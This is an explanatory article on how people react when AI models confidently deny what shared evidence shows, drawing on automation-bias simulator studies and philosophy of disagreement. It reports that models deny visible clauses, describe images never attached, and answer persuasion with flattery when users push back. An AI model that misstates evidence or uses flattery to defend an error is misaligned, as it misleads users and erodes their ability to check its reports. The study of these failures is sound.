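# How confident AI contradictions about shared evidence affect human judgment and trust

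## What counts as a confident contradiction about shared evidence

AI assistants answer questions about material that people supply, such as contracts, photographs, videos and software test logs. Sometimes an assistant contradicts that material without hedging while the person has it open on the same screen. Research from several fields, some much older than chatbots, is relevant to what people do next and how the contradiction affects their trust in the assistant and in their own judgment.

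For example, a tenant might upload a forty-page lease and ask an AI assistant whether the landlord must give notice before entering. The assistant says no. The tenant finds a sentence on page 31 requiring 24 hours' notice and pastes it into the chat with the page number. The assistant replies that the document contains no such sentence.

The lease is *shared evidence*, meaning material that both the person and the AI can consult. The reply is a *false denial*, a confident statement by an AI that contradicts what the shared evidence shows. The term also covers confident claims that something is present when it is absent. A hedged error, such as "I can't find that sentence, could you check the page?", is not a false denial, because it asks the tenant to check the lease, where the mistake will be visible.

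Ordinary wrong advice is different from a false denial of shared evidence. If the assistant had wrongly said that local courts never enforce notice clauses, a tenant without legal training would have had nothing to compare the answer with, and their belief in it would need little explanation. After a false denial, the tenant can quickly check the answer against the evidence. However, objecting does not always settle the matter. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* describes a Harvard study in which consultants tried to expose mistakes in a model's output. The more they pushed back, the more the model used persuasion, including flattery.

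The meaning of accepting an AI's contradiction depends on whether the person can still see the evidence, has to remember it, or never saw it. If page 31 is still on the screen, a tenant who accepts the denial has either set aside text they could read or never really looked at it. If the tenant read the clause last week and no longer has the file, they can only compare the assistant's claim with their memory, and people remember exact wording badly. Accepting the denial may then be a sensible loss of confidence, or it may be an example of what eyewitness researchers call the *misinformation effect*, in which false information received after an event changes a witness's report. If the tenant never opened the attachment, accepting the denial shows only that opening it did not seem worth the trouble, not how people weigh what they see against what a machine tells them. Experiments mix these situations,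 and the rate of acceptance in one does not carry over to the others.

### Reliance, trust and their failures

*Reliance* is acting on the AI's answer, which an observer can count. For example, the tenant drops a complaint to the landlord because the assistant found no clause. *Trust* is an attitude, which researchers usually measure by questionnaire, such as by having the tenant rate the assistant's dependability out of seven. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) distinguishes the two and notes that the relation between them is not linear. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) treats trust as a predictor of reliance, but there can still be many exceptions, such as a tenant who thinks little of the assistant but relies on it because they are too tired to argue.

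*Overreliance* is following the AI when it is wrong and the person could have done better alone, as when the tenant withdraws a well-founded complaint. *Underreliance* is rejecting the AI when it is right, as when the tenant keeps citing a clause that the current lease really does lack. To count either, an experimenter can ask for an answer, show the AI's answer, and ask again. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) sorts the results in this way:

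| | The person switches to the AI's answer | The person keeps the first answer |
|---|---|---|
| The person was right, the AI is wrong | overreliance | correct self-reliance |
| The person was wrong, the AI is right | correct reliance on the AI | underreliance |

When the person and the AI agree from the start, the method can't show whether the advice had any influence. Some researchers define overreliance more loosely, as any acceptance of wrong advice, which includes cases where people would have been wrong anyway. For false denials, the difference between the two definitions should be small if the evidence is easy to read and large if it is a blurry scan.

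An assistant that contradicts a user may be correct, as in the bottom row of the table. Perhaps the tenant was reading last year's lease, or a sample contract in the appendix. Someone who resists every contradiction never over-relies on the assistant but also rejects every valid correction. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) therefore adopts a definition of appropriate reliance as the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect and to act on the difference. High scores alone do not demonstrate that ability, because people who always follow a very accurate system also score well. In the question-answering games of *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), where teams could consult two AIs, teams missed 3.9% of their opportunities for help, and the AIs misled them in 1.7% of the cases in which they had started out right. These percentages have different denominators, so they do not show which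 problem did more harm. When both AIs agreed on a wrong answer, the share of initially correct cases in which teams were misled rose above 10%.

Research on automation has an older term, *automation bias*, for relying on an automated message instead of checking other information. For example, a clerk approves a refund because the software marks it as due, without opening the account. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) divides the resulting mistakes into two kinds. A *commission error* is following an automated instruction that other available information contradicts, as when a clerk pays a supplier twice because the software reports a failed payment, although the bank statement on the desk lists the payment. An *omission error* is missing a problem because the automated aid did not report it, as when an engineer ships code because the AI's summary of a test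 log mentioned no failures. If the AI had instead stated that the log contains no failed test, it would have made a false denial, and shipping the code would be closer to a commission error. The consequence would be the same, but the engineer would have had a specific claim to check against the log.

Some studies define automation bias more broadly. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), which compares the US Military Academy with the general public, counts any case of following incorrect advice. In rounds where respondents could confirm the right answer by eye, the rate was 9.0% in one sample and 3.9% in the other. The study covers only commission errors, and these rates don't distinguish people who looked at the evidence and still followed the wrong advice from people who never looked.

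### Failure to check and discounting

The research repeatedly offers two explanations of deference: *failure to check*, where the person never consulted the contrary evidence, and *discounting*, where the person took it in but gave it too little weight. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) makes a similar distinction, saying that users may overlook cues that signal an error, or may regard the system as superior to their own judgement.

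Definitions of automation bias tend to assume an answer to whether the person checked the evidence. "A substitute for checking" implies that they didn't, while the Safety Report's definition, overrelying on automated outputs "while discounting contradictory information", implies that they did. An observer can't tell the two apart, because the tenant drops the complaint in both cases.

Some findings would help distinguish failure to check from discounting. Failure to check gains support if logs show that people who gave way had not opened the file, or if errors mostly disappear once the relevant page is on the screen and takes no effort to read. If people write down what the page shows, read the AI's denial, and then change their answer with the page still in front of them, that supports discounting. Eye-tracking data would be more ambiguous, because a person can look at a line without registering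 it. Asking people afterwards what they saw is worse, since the denial may already have altered what they report. Saying that people give evidence "too little weight" also presupposes some idea of the right weight, which depends on how reliable the AI and the person each are at the task.

Much existing evidence fits both accounts. The Safety Report cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 participants reviewed suggested annotations. Participants were less likely to correct an AI's wrong suggestions when correcting them took extra effort, and when they held favourable attitudes towards AI. The effect of effort resembles failure to check, but the extra effort was in correcting errors, so participants might well have noticed them and let them pass. Favourable attitudes could make people look less, or believe less of what they saw.

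Making the evidence easier to access should help people who did not look at it, but will do little for people who looked and still believed the AI.

### How a model comes to deny what is there

The evidence may not be fully shared. The tenant reads the file itself, but the model receives only what the service passes to it, which may be a smaller image, an excerpt, or nothing.

An AI model may receive a smaller version of a picture than the one the user sent. *Know When to Zoom* (Vohra and Xu, 2026) gives the example of a car 20 pixels wide in a large drone photo, which is about 6 pixels wide by the time it reaches Anthropic's Claude. Vohra and Xu put 601 questions about small objects in large photos to seven current models. When a detail had been lost, Claude and Google's Gemini both answered about half the time that they could not tell, but Gemini gave a confident wrong answer in 43% to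 48% of these cases and Claude in 5% to 9%. Sending the same photos with close-up tiles raised the accuracy of both by 11 to 15 percentage points, so a good part of the problem was how the photos were delivered. Sometimes the model receives no picture at all. *MIRAGE* (2026) reports that models of the GPT-5 and Gemini 3 generation, asked about an image that nobody had attached, confidently described its details more than 60% of the time on average. A user whose upload has failed may therefore get a fluent description of a different picture, with no sign that anything went wrong.

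A model can also answer from expectation even when it receives an intact image. *Seeing is Believing* (Ma, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) includes a picture of a boy writing 110 as the answer to a sum that equals 114. Asked what the boy wrote, most mainstream models answer 114. To measure this tendency, the researchers first asked each model the questions without the images, then added the images to the questions it got wrong. GPT-5.5 repeated its original answer on 26% of those questions, Gemini 3 Flash on 29% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 30%. The test uses rare scenes chosen to clash with expectation, so everyday rates should be lower.

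The rates are lower, at least for flat denials. *MissingBench-Verified* (Luo, Guo and colleagues, 2026) asked nine 2026 models whether a named part of an object was visible in a photograph. When the part was in plain view, the models called it "not visible" in 0.2% to 5.8% of photos. When the researchers had edited the part out, the models correctly reported it missing only 40% to 70% of the time. So with ordinary photographs, the more common false statement is that something is there when it isn't. A model may also deny that an object is there even though it has detected it. *Two Causes, Not One* (Si, Yin and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that answered "no" when asked about a spoon in someone's hand, although its internal attention had settled on the right spot. The paper attributes the denial to low confidence in turning the visual signal into words, but its experiments used older,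 weaker models.

When the shared evidence is a document, the most common suspicion is that the text was too long. OpenAI's *Optimizing File Uploads in ChatGPT Enterprise*, an undated help page that names older models, says that the service gives the model the first 110,000 tokens (word fragments) of a long document and sends the rest to a search index. From the rest, the model receives only the passages that a search returns, and the GPT-series models run one search per question. A forty-page lease fits within that limit, but a merger agreement with its annexes may not, and a search that uses the wrong phrase can fail to return a sentence near the end.

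A search that comes up empty justifies "I did not find it", but it justifies "it is not there" only if the material searched is complete and covers the full scope of the question. *When Absence Is Evidence* (Min, Edemacu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models make this distinction. In one example, the question is whether any paper at a conference had a certain phrase in its title, and the model sees a list of titles that don't contain it. If the list is the official index of all titles, the answer is no. If the same list is the top twenty results of a keyword search, the answer is unknown. Without special instructions, three fairly small models gave an unjustified "no" in 37%, 41% and 76% of the cases that called for "unknown". When only the type of source hinted that the list was partial, the models recognised this at most 28% of the time, even after being told the rule. An assistant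 working from search results over a long contract is in much the same position.

Length by itself may be less of a problem than repetition. Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, hid one fact in up to 32,000 tokens of neutral filler, and a small model retrieved it at least 96% of the time. Accuracy fell to between 11% and 21% when the filler was made of statements in the same form as the fact, some of which gave a rival value for the same item. Legal documents often contain such rival values, such as a notice period and the amendment that changes it. But the models in the retrieval test had at most 3 billion parameters, far fewer than the assistants people use, so the direction of the effect is more informative than its size.

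False denials are also hard to catch, because a denial has no passage to quote. In *VERGE* (2026), a system that extracts symptoms from clinical notes and verifies them against cited text, negative claims typically come with no evidence for the verifier to assess. The developers tried using the model's own uncertainty as a warning sign, and 53 of the 571 negative claims it flagged were wrong.

The remaining cause is time. A model's training data stop at some date, and van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, found that models place the present close to that date. Telling a model the year changed the year it stated when asked in 94.6% of trials, but changed the year implied by its choice of verb tense in only 1.7%. Models can also fail to use newer knowledge they have. *ViAdminShift* (2026) tested 16 models on Vietnam's 2025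 administrative reform. On one group of questions, 12 of them gave only the pre-reform answer at least 89% of the time when the prompt stated no date, and the paper warns against mistaking this default for missing knowledge. Web search should help if the system uses it. CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026) attributes ChatGPT's reply "That didn't happen", about a real event a few hours old, to an unreliable decision about when to search.

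Gemini models tend to doubt recent dates, and old data only partly explain why. Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* traces the tendency largely to fine-tuning, the stage at which a model learns from example answers. The researchers tested for it with 800 requests to summarise documents dated 2026. A Gemini model kept the tendency when fine-tuned on another Gemini's answers, but not when fine-tuned on answers to the same prompts from a different developer's training set. Removing the examples that mentioned dates made almost no difference.

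## When it is reasonable to believe the AI over one's own eyes

Someone who accepts an AI's false denial of what they saw ends up with a false belief, but may still have reasoned well. People sometimes misperceive things, and an assistant that is right more often than its user will usually be right when the two disagree. Whether someone deferred too readily depends on what a sensible person would have believed with the same information. A short calculation is enough to work this out in simple cases, and philosophers have argued about the harder ones since the 2000s.

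### Two conflicting reports

Suppose a person sees a clause in a document, and an AI with the same document answers that the clause is absent. Let *h* be the probability that the person correctly judges whether the clause is present, and *a* the same probability for the AI. Assume for now that documents with and without the clause are equally common, that each party's accuracy is the same for both kinds, and that their errors are independent.

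The disagreement can have come about in two ways. Either the clause is there, so that the person is right and the AI wrong, which has probability h(1 − a), or the clause is not there and the reverse holds, which has probability (1 − h)a. Each also carries a factor of one half for the even prior odds, which cancels. Dividing one by the other gives the odds that the clause is present:

odds = [h/(1 − h)] × [(1 − a)/a]

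If the person is 95% reliable and the AI 99%, then out of 10,000 questions, only the person is right on 95 and only the AI on 495. The person is therefore right in 95 of 590 disagreements, or about 16%.

Someone who can look only once should side with the AI in all 590 cases, and will be misled in 95 of them. An experimenter would count each of those 95 as overreliance, even though siding with the AI every time was reasonable.

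If the person looks again, and the second look is also 95% reliable with errors independent of the first, seeing the clause again raises the odds that it is there by another factor of 19, to a probability of 78%. Not seeing it lowers the probability to 1%. The table shows how the result depends on the person's reliability when the AI's is 99%.

| Person's reliability | Chance the person is right after one look | After a second, independent look with the same result |
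|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4% | 14% |
| 95% | 16% | 78% |
| 99% | 50% | 99% |
| 99.9% | 91% | over 99.9% |

When a person and an AI have each looked once and disagree, it is more reasonable to believe whichever is more reliable on that kind of question. Deferring to the AI can make sense when the judgment is hard, such as deciding whether two photographs show the same stranger. It rarely makes sense for a legible sentence, which people read correctly almost every time. For cases in between, looking again for a few seconds will often settle more than thinking about whom to trust.

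### Where the assumptions fail

A tired reader easily skips a sentence but hardly ever reads one that isn't there. For false denials, the most misleading assumption is that these two errors are equally common. Suppose the reader overlooks 10% of clauses and sees a nonexistent one once in a thousand documents, and the AI is still 99% reliable. If the reader sees a clause and the AI denies it, the reader is right about 90% of the time. If the AI reports a clause that the reader didn't see, the AI is right about 91% of the time. But the once-in-a-thousand figure has to cover misunderstandings as well as misreadings, and opening last year's lease by mistake is probably more common than hallucinating a sentence.

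AI models' affirmations and denials also differ in strength as evidence. In the photograph tests by Luo and colleagues, models were at least about seven times as likely to call a part "not visible" when it was missing as when it was in plain view. They were at most about three times as likely to call a part visible when it was there as when it was missing. For those photographs, the denials were therefore better evidence than the affirmations.

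The even prior odds matter as well. If nine in ten leases contain a notice clause, the 16% in the first example becomes 63%.

Correlated errors strengthen the case for believing the more reliable party, whether that is the person or the AI. When both make the same mistake they agree, so shared errors never show up as disagreements. If the person also made half of the AI's errors in the first example, the person would be right in 10% of disagreements instead of 16%.

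A second look adds less evidence when it is likely to repeat the first look's errors. A person who misread a smudged digit will probably misread it again. If half of all first-look errors recur, seeing the clause a second time raises the chance that it is there from 16% to only 27%, compared with 78% if the errors were independent. Changing the method helps, for instance by searching the document for the exact phrase, enlarging the image, or asking a colleague who hasn't heard about the dispute. Asking the same assistant the same question again mostly repeats the same look. Kelly (2011), in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, makes a similar point about people. If students hold a view because their teacher holds it, their agreement adds nothing to the evidence that the teacher's opinion already provided.

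An AI that is right 99% of the time on average may do much worse on a particular question. If it is only 60% reliable when the relevant page is missing from the excerpt it received, a person who is 95% reliable would be right in 93% of disagreements about such pages. The person usually can't see what the AI received, but has reason to use the lower figure when the file is very long or the disagreement is about a tiny detail in a large photo.

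### Disagreement between equals

If the person and the AI are equally reliable, the formula gives even odds, however reliable they are. Several philosophers have used examples to reach the same conclusion about disagreements between people. In *Reasonable Religious Disagreements*, Feldman imagines two honest people with comparable eyesight looking out a window. One seems to see the dean standing in the middle of the quad, and the other sees nobody there. Feldman stipulates that the dean is out there fairly often, so the sighting is not improbable. He argues that after the two have told each other what they see, both should suspend judgment, since neither has any reason to think the problem lies with the other.

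*Epistemology of Disagreement* (Christensen, 2007) gives an example that uses arithmetic instead of eyesight. Two friends split a restaurant bill in their heads, as they have often done, with equally good records. One gets $43 a share and the other gets $45. Christensen thinks each friend should now consider the two answers about equally likely to be right. Neither should favor an answer because it is their own, just as neither should trust a watch more because it is on their own wrist when the other's equally good watch shows a different time.

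This position is called the *equal weight view*. In *Reflection and Disagreement*, Elga (2006) states it in a form that also covers unequal parties. Before a disagreement, you could estimate how likely you would be to be right in a disagreement of that kind, setting aside your reasoning on the disputed question. After the disagreement, that estimate should be your probability that you are right. The calculation with h and a is one way to work out that estimate.

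In Elga's main argument against favouring oneself, two equally good judges watch a long series of horse races and never learn the official results. If every disagreement entitled one of them to be 70% sure of being right, that judge could eventually become almost certain of having the better record without checking a single race, which is absurd. AI users can make the same mistake by scoring each disagreement according to their own first impression and concluding that the assistant is hopeless. But a tenant with the lease at hand, unlike the judges, can check who was right. If the tenant settles each dispute by a fresh and fairly independent check, the resulting score is real evidence about the assistant.

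Kelly rejects the equal weight view. Suppose two peers study the same evidence, which makes a hypothesis 20% likely. One correctly estimates 20%, and the other misjudges the evidence and estimates 80%. The equal weight view, as Kelly reads it, would move both to 50% based on their two opinions alone, whatever the evidence was. Kelly's alternative, the *total evidence view*, counts both the original evidence and the opinions, in proportions that vary from case to case. The peer who was right should still move somewhat toward the other's estimate. Similarly, if every colleague independently judges a mathematician's sound proof faulty, the mathematician should become less certain of it, because people can't always tell when they have reasoned well.

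The formula for h and a is open to the same objection, because it includes page 31 only as a report by someone who is 95% reliable. In *Disagreement, Question-Begging and Epistemic Self-Criticism*, Christensen replies for the equal weight view that people who respond properly to a disagreement must still respond properly to everything else. The peer who misjudged the evidence should still correct that error, and averaging a good judgment with a bad one does not automatically produce a rational belief. In practice this means rereading the page, which Kelly would be unlikely to object to.

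The dispute is not settled. According to *more hope for conciliationism*, the view that disagreement should significantly lower one's confidence has received largely negative attention since those early papers. The dispute matters less for false denials than one might expect. Kelly agrees that two spectators who see different winners in a very close horse race should suspend judgment, and both camps say people may keep their belief when the other party's answer is absurd. They disagree about cases where the evidence takes judgment to assess, such as whether a vaguely worded clause imposes a duty to give notice.

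### When the denial is absurd

In Christensen's variant of the restaurant case, the friend announces that each share is $450, more than the whole bill. Hardly anyone thinks the two answers deserve equal weight, but this is surprisingly hard to explain on the equal weight view. Being very sure of one's own answer is not enough to justify favoring it. Christensen imagines someone who adds up the numbers on a friend's lottery ticket, finds that it has lost, and then hears the friend do the same sum and announce a win. The first person began with odds of a million to one against a win, but should now take the possibility seriously, because either of them could have made a mistake in the addition.

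Christensen explains that comparing a share with the total is far more reliable than mental arithmetic, and that the friend has evidently not made this comparison. Elga argues that, before doing any sums, one would already have said that if a friend's answer seemed utterly insane, the friend was probably the one in error. But if each party finds the other's answer insane, this reason to favor one's own answer may disappear, depending on how such disagreements have turned out before. Kelly argues that the total on the bill is also evidence, and that it overwhelms the friend's opinion. Bogardus, in *A Vindication of the Equal-Weight View*, defends equal weight but finds both Christensen's and Elga's explanations inadequate.

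The closest case to a false denial in this literature is one Christensen discusses in the later paper, in which you see someone sitting at your table and your friend insists that nobody is there. An ordinary slip can't explain this, so the cause must be something strange, such as a joke, a lie, drugs or a psychotic episode. You can largely rule these out for yourself, but not for your friend. Christensen calls this advantage *personal information*, a term he borrows from the philosopher Jennifer Lackey. In Lackey (2008), *A justificationist view of disagreement’s epistemic significance*, the force of a disagreement depends partly on what people know about their own situation, and partly on how confident they were justified in being beforehand. Christensen adds that the reasoning does not beg the question, because you could have worked it out before looking at the table.

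Some explanations that would be strange for a person are ordinary for an AI. An upload fails, the service shrinks the image, or a search returns the wrong passages. Suppose such failures reduce the AI to guessing 2% of the time and it is otherwise 99.9% reliable, which makes it about 99% reliable overall. If a person who is 99.9% reliable sees a clause and the AI denies it, the chance that the AI is guessing rises from 2% to 84%. If the person is 95% reliable, it rises only to 17%. A denial is therefore strong evidence of a malfunction when the detail is plain to see, but weak evidence when the detail is blurry. The malfunction may be confined to one file, so the tenant has good reason to doubt the assistant's other answers about the lease but much less reason to doubt what it said last week about a recipe.

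### Whether an AI is a peer

Feldman defines epistemic peers as people who are roughly equal in intelligence, reasoning powers, background information and so on. This is hard to apply to an AI, which may know far more law than the tenant but not have page 31. Elga's definition is easier to apply. He defines a peer as someone you consider as likely as you to be mistaken if you disagree about the question at hand. By that standard, the tenant can consider the assistant less likely to be mistaken about what "reasonable notice" means in law, but more likely to be mistaken about whether the words appear in the file.

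The calculation doesn't require the AI to have beliefs or a mind. Kelly compares other people's judgments to litmus paper, whose colour is evidence of acid only because it reliably indicates it. A forecaster's opinion is evidence of rain for the same reason, and an AI's output can be evidence too.

### What confidence adds

The same test applies to confidence. A firm tone is informative only if the AI is firm more often when it is right than when it is wrong. Suppose an AI is right 90% of the time and a person is right 95% of the time. If the AI is equally firm whether right or wrong, the person is right in 68% of disagreements, whatever the AI's tone. If it is instead firm in 90% of its right answers and 30% of its wrong ones, the person has a 41% chance of being right when the AI firmly contradicts them and a 94% chance when it hedges.

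Given the results of Vohra and Xu's small-object tests, the same firm sentence about a tiny car in a drone photo should carry less weight when it comes from Gemini than when it comes from Claude. Users of a single assistant can also judge by whether it sounds more or less sure than usual. Christensen rules out this kind of clue in the restaurant case by stipulating that neither friend felt more or less confident than usual. The clue is also missing when an assistant sounds equally sure of everything.

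People's confidence in their own eyes needs the same scrutiny. Christensen imagines two savants who can each "just see" whether an eight-digit number is prime, and whose records are excellent but imperfect. When they disagree, each still seems to see the answer, but each should become less sure of it. Feeling certain is evidence of being right only if people usually don't feel certain when they are wrong.

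Repeating a claim is another way of stating confidence. When the tenant objects and the assistant repeats its denial, the repetition is evidence that the assistant is right only if it backs down more often when it is wrong. Suppose that, when challenged, it stands by 95% of its correct denials and 80% of its incorrect ones. The repeated denial then raises the odds that the assistant is right by only about a fifth.

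## Simulator experiments in which automated messages contradict the instruments

People who disagree with an AI assistant rarely know how reliable each side is, so they can't easily tell which is probably right. In the 1990s, the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka, working with NASA, began the flight-simulator experiments from which the term "automation bias" comes. Their experiments removed much of this uncertainty. In the versions with students, they told participants beforehand that the instruments were always right and that the automated messages sometimes weren't, then displayed messages that contradicted the instruments.

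### Students who knew the gauges were right

Skitka's NASA report *Automation* describes an experiment in which 80 undergraduates each flew eight simulated flights on a desktop computer, each lasting just over eight minutes. The students mostly attended to a joystick task, keeping a marker aligned with a moving target. They also had to press a button whenever their aircraft passed a waypoint on a map, another when one of four gauges entered its red zone, and "reset" when three gauges did so together. A gauge returned to normal after ten seconds whether or not the student had responded.

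Half the students also had an automated monitoring aid, a panel on the same screen that announced events and indicated what to press. The experimenters warned this group that the aid could miss events or give faulty information, and said that the other instruments were 100% accurate. Everyone in the group remembered afterwards that the gauges were accurate.

The aid handled 88 of 100 events correctly. It gave no message for six and gave an instruction that the gauges or the map contradicted for another six, for example by naming the wrong button when three gauges were in the red. The students without an aid had only the instruments.

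| What the aid did | Events | Students with the aid | Students without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave a correct instruction | 88 | 83.0 correct responses | 71.9 correct responses |
| Stayed silent | 6 | 2.4 missed | 0.2 missed |
| Gave a contradicted instruction | 6 | 3.9 followed | no instruction to follow |

On average, students followed 3.92 of the 6 contradicted instructions, or 65%. Only one student followed none, and nearly half followed five or six.

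The aid's instructions were right 94% of the time, but the students' average estimate was 82%. As far as that estimate measures trust, they trusted the aid less than it deserved, so an inflated opinion of it can't explain why they relied on it even when it was visibly wrong. As expected, students who estimated more wrong instructions made fewer commission errors. (Skitka's discussion states the opposite, but the correlations in the report's table are negative.) Commission errors were more strongly correlated, at about 0.6 each, with the belief that the aid made responses more accurate and the feeling that it allowed the student to off-load responsibility for the gauges and waypoints.

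The belief about accuracy was correct overall. Students with the aid responded correctly to 88.7 events out of 100, against 83.7 for students without it. However, a student who obeyed every instruction and missed everything the aid missed would have scored 88. The students with the aid scored barely higher than that, although they had perfect instruments on the same screen. The aid also did not free up enough attention to improve their joystick tracking.

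The evidence on omission errors is stronger in one respect, because the students without an aid provide a baseline. They missed 3% of the events that the aid failed to report, while students with the aid missed 41%, so general inattention is not the cause. Commission errors have no such baseline, but the experimenters counted only responses that matched the aid's instruction, and random slips would rarely have matched it.

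### Pilots and the false engine fire

Students have little training and little at stake in a simulator, so Mosier, Skitka, Heers and Burdick (1998) tested professional pilots of automated aircraft. The pilots flew simulated trips from Los Angeles to San Francisco with displays much like those of a Boeing 747-400. While preparing the pilots, the experimenters reminded them that five indicators other than the alerting system could show an engine fire. In flight, the alerting system displayed a false fire message.

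Virtually all the pilots shut down an engine, according to Aviation Today. Yet in a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots said that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

When pilots described how they had made their decisions, some remembered confirming cues that had never been there. The researchers called this *phantom memory*, and it recurred in a later experiment with two-person professional crews. *Addressing the Challenges in NextGen Decision Making* (Mosier, Fischer and Orasanu, 2012) connects it with a tendency to see what one expects instead of what is there.

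Phantom memory has at least two possible explanations. A pilot may have glanced at the other indicators and seen what the message had led them to expect. Or the pilot may never have looked, and later come to remember checking because a competent pilot would have checked. Experiments on how people confuse the sources of their memories are relevant to the second explanation. In either case, a pilot who sincerely remembers a second fire indication will report having checked the message, so interviews after an incident are likely to undercount how often pilots defer to such messages.

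A single event is weak evidence for a general rate. Shutting down an engine can also be a precaution, since a pilot may partly doubt the message but fear the consequences of ignoring a real fire. The pilots said it would be safer not to act, which counts against this reading, but they said so after the flight, with no alarm in front of them.

Mosier and her co-authors report that, among the professional pilots, those with more experience were more prone to automation bias. They also cite a 1994 study by Riley in which experienced pilots were more likely than students to keep relying on automated systems that had failed.

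### Skitka's test of the two explanations

The simulator results fit both failure to check and discounting. To separate the two, Skitka ran three further studies in which students did not have to check the gauges themselves, because a written scenario stated both what a computer was reporting and what the gauges showed. The students had to pass a test of whether they understood the conflict before they chose what to do. Discounting would be the better explanation if they still favoured the computer, and failure to check would be the better one if that preference disappeared.

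In the airplane version, 70 students imagined being a pilot who hears a loud bang and smells smoke. The computer reports that engine 1 is on fire and recommends turning it off, while the gauges show that engine 1 is normal and engine 2 is failing. Each student made 18 choices, one for each combination of the computer's stated reliability (90%, 80% or 50%), the gauges' stated reliability (the same three levels) and the distance to the nearest airport (close or far). Choosing the computer scored +1 and choosing the gauges −1, so a group with no preference would average zero.

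The average was 0.01. When one source was more reliable, the great majority of students followed it, regardless of which source it was or how far away the airport was.

An average near zero can result from opposite biases cancelling out, and the individual scores did cluster around +0.33 and −0.33. Skitka takes this as a sign that some people systematically prefer automation and others prefer gauges. But the scores could also reflect a milder preference that only decided ties. In six of the 18 choices, the two sources were equally reliable. A student who always followed the more reliable source would score exactly +0.33 by settling all six ties in the computer's favour, or −0.33 by settling them in favour of the gauges, without making a mistake in either case.

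The other two versions tested another possible explanation, that people simply prefer action. In the simulator, the aid's messages had always been instructions to act, while the gauges often indicated that no action was needed. In the car version, with 69 students, half read that an on-board computer was warning of an overheating engine and recommending an immediate stop, although the gauges were normal. The other half read that the gauges showed the problem but the computer reported none, even after the driver pressed a button to make it check again. The nuclear version, with 61 students, had the same structure, but the disputed action was an emergency reactor shutdown.

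Again the students showed no overall preference for the computer, with averages of −0.01 for the car and 0.04 for the reactor. But they clearly preferred to act. In the nuclear version, the average was 0.36 when the computer indicated a shutdown and −0.38 when the gauges did, so just under 70% of choices went to whichever source indicated one. The preference was stronger when the students read that an overheating reactor could release radioactivity. In the car version, they preferred to stop in a safe neighbourhood, where stopping carried little risk, but showed no such preference in a dangerous one.

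For half of the reactor students, the gauges showed the problem while the computer raised no alarm and, when asked to check again, reported that all systems were fine. This is close to a false denial, and most of these students' choices followed the gauges, which is mildly encouraging. However, a reactor gauge in the danger zone calls for action in a way that a clause on page 31 of a lease does not. When a denial lets people drop a tedious task, they may have no preference for action to counter it.

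Skitka concluded that people make commission errors mainly because they fail to check the instruments, which the report calls "short-circuited" analysis, and that they do not discount instruments merely because a computer disagrees. Skitka presented this as good news, because designers can change where people look more easily than they can change a deep-seated belief that computers know best.

The scenarios may understate the bias that appears under workload, though. Students answering the questionnaire had no target to track and no gauge that would reset in ten seconds. They saw both reliabilities in one sentence, which comes close to telling people how to choose. In the simulator, students had to find and read the right gauge while steering, often after a long run of correct instructions. The scenarios also described each gauge in words, so nobody could misread a needle or look at one without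 taking it in. They are good evidence that people with time and explicit figures will weigh a computer and an instrument sensibly, but they can't establish that every student who followed the aid in the simulator had failed to look at the gauge.

### Looking but not seeing

Later experiments recorded what people looked up before they made a mistake. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, asked participants to supervise a simulated life-support system using an automated aid that diagnosed faults. Participants could check a diagnosis by opening the relevant system data, and the software recorded what they opened.

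When the aid gave a wrong diagnosis, some people accepted it after an incomplete check, as Skitka's account would predict. Others opened all the data they needed, which contradicted the diagnosis, and accepted it anyway. Manzey and his co-authors think some people in this second group may have noticed the contradiction and discounted it. Others in this group seem to have processed the data so inattentively that they never noticed the contradiction, an effect the researchers compare to "looking but not seeing".

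Parasuraman and Manzey had already proposed a theory consistent with this in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), a review of the earlier experiments. They argue that automation bias overlaps with complacency, meaning poor monitoring of an automated system, and that attention plays a central part in both. Complacency appears mostly when other tasks compete with monitoring for a person's attention. On this view, a person can look at contrary evidence and still neglect it, because they must also attend to it before it can change their decision.

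An inattentive look fits neither of the explanations Skitka compared, that people fail to check or that they discount the contrary information. An activity log would count the look as a check, but the person never took in the contrary information and so could not have discounted it. Skitka's scenarios could not produce such a look. Her results and Manzey's are compatible if most commission errors under workload are failures of attention, some of which happen after the person has opened the right page.

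People who reject a wrong message can still get the answer wrong. *Fast, Accurate, but Sometimes Too-Compelling Support* (2023) reports a visual-search experiment in which an augmented-reality headset gave cues that were sometimes wrong. When the cue was wrong, people made errors about 92% of the time if it marked a location and 60% of the time if it was an icon. The researchers attribute most of the errors with location cues, but only about half of those with icons, to blind following. They attribute the rest to people's own fallible judgment. The icon also slowed people down, apparently because they examined the object more thoroughly before confirming it. Measuring deference only by the error rate after wrong advice will therefore overstate it, and by more when the task is hard.

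### What reduced the errors

Skitka's report also describes a simulator experiment that tested several remedies with 144 students. Forty-eight flew alone and the others flew in pairs, as pilot and co-pilot. A third of the crews were told that they could check the aid's instructions against the instruments, and another third were told that they must. The remaining third were also told that they must check, and were given an explanation of omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. For half of the crews, the screen also showed "Verify" with every instruction.

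Only the explanation reduced commission errors. Participants who received it averaged 2.59 out of a possible 6, compared with 3.84 for those told only that they could check. Those ordered to check, but given no explanation, averaged 3.31, which was not reliably different from 3.84. The group given the explanation had also been ordered to check, so its improvement must have come from learning about the errors. That group still followed 43% of the contradicted instructions. None of the measures reduced omission errors. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick report the same overall result in their journal article on the experiment.

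Students missed 31% of the unannounced events on average, and pairs did no better than students working alone. If two people each missed that many independently, both would miss the same event only about 10% of the time, so the pairs' lapses can't have been independent. Skitka discusses social loafing, the tendency to make less effort in a group, as one reason to expect little from a second person. Another is that the co-pilots also had 75 two-digit multiplications to work through, which probably makes them comparable to a reviewer with a lot of other work.

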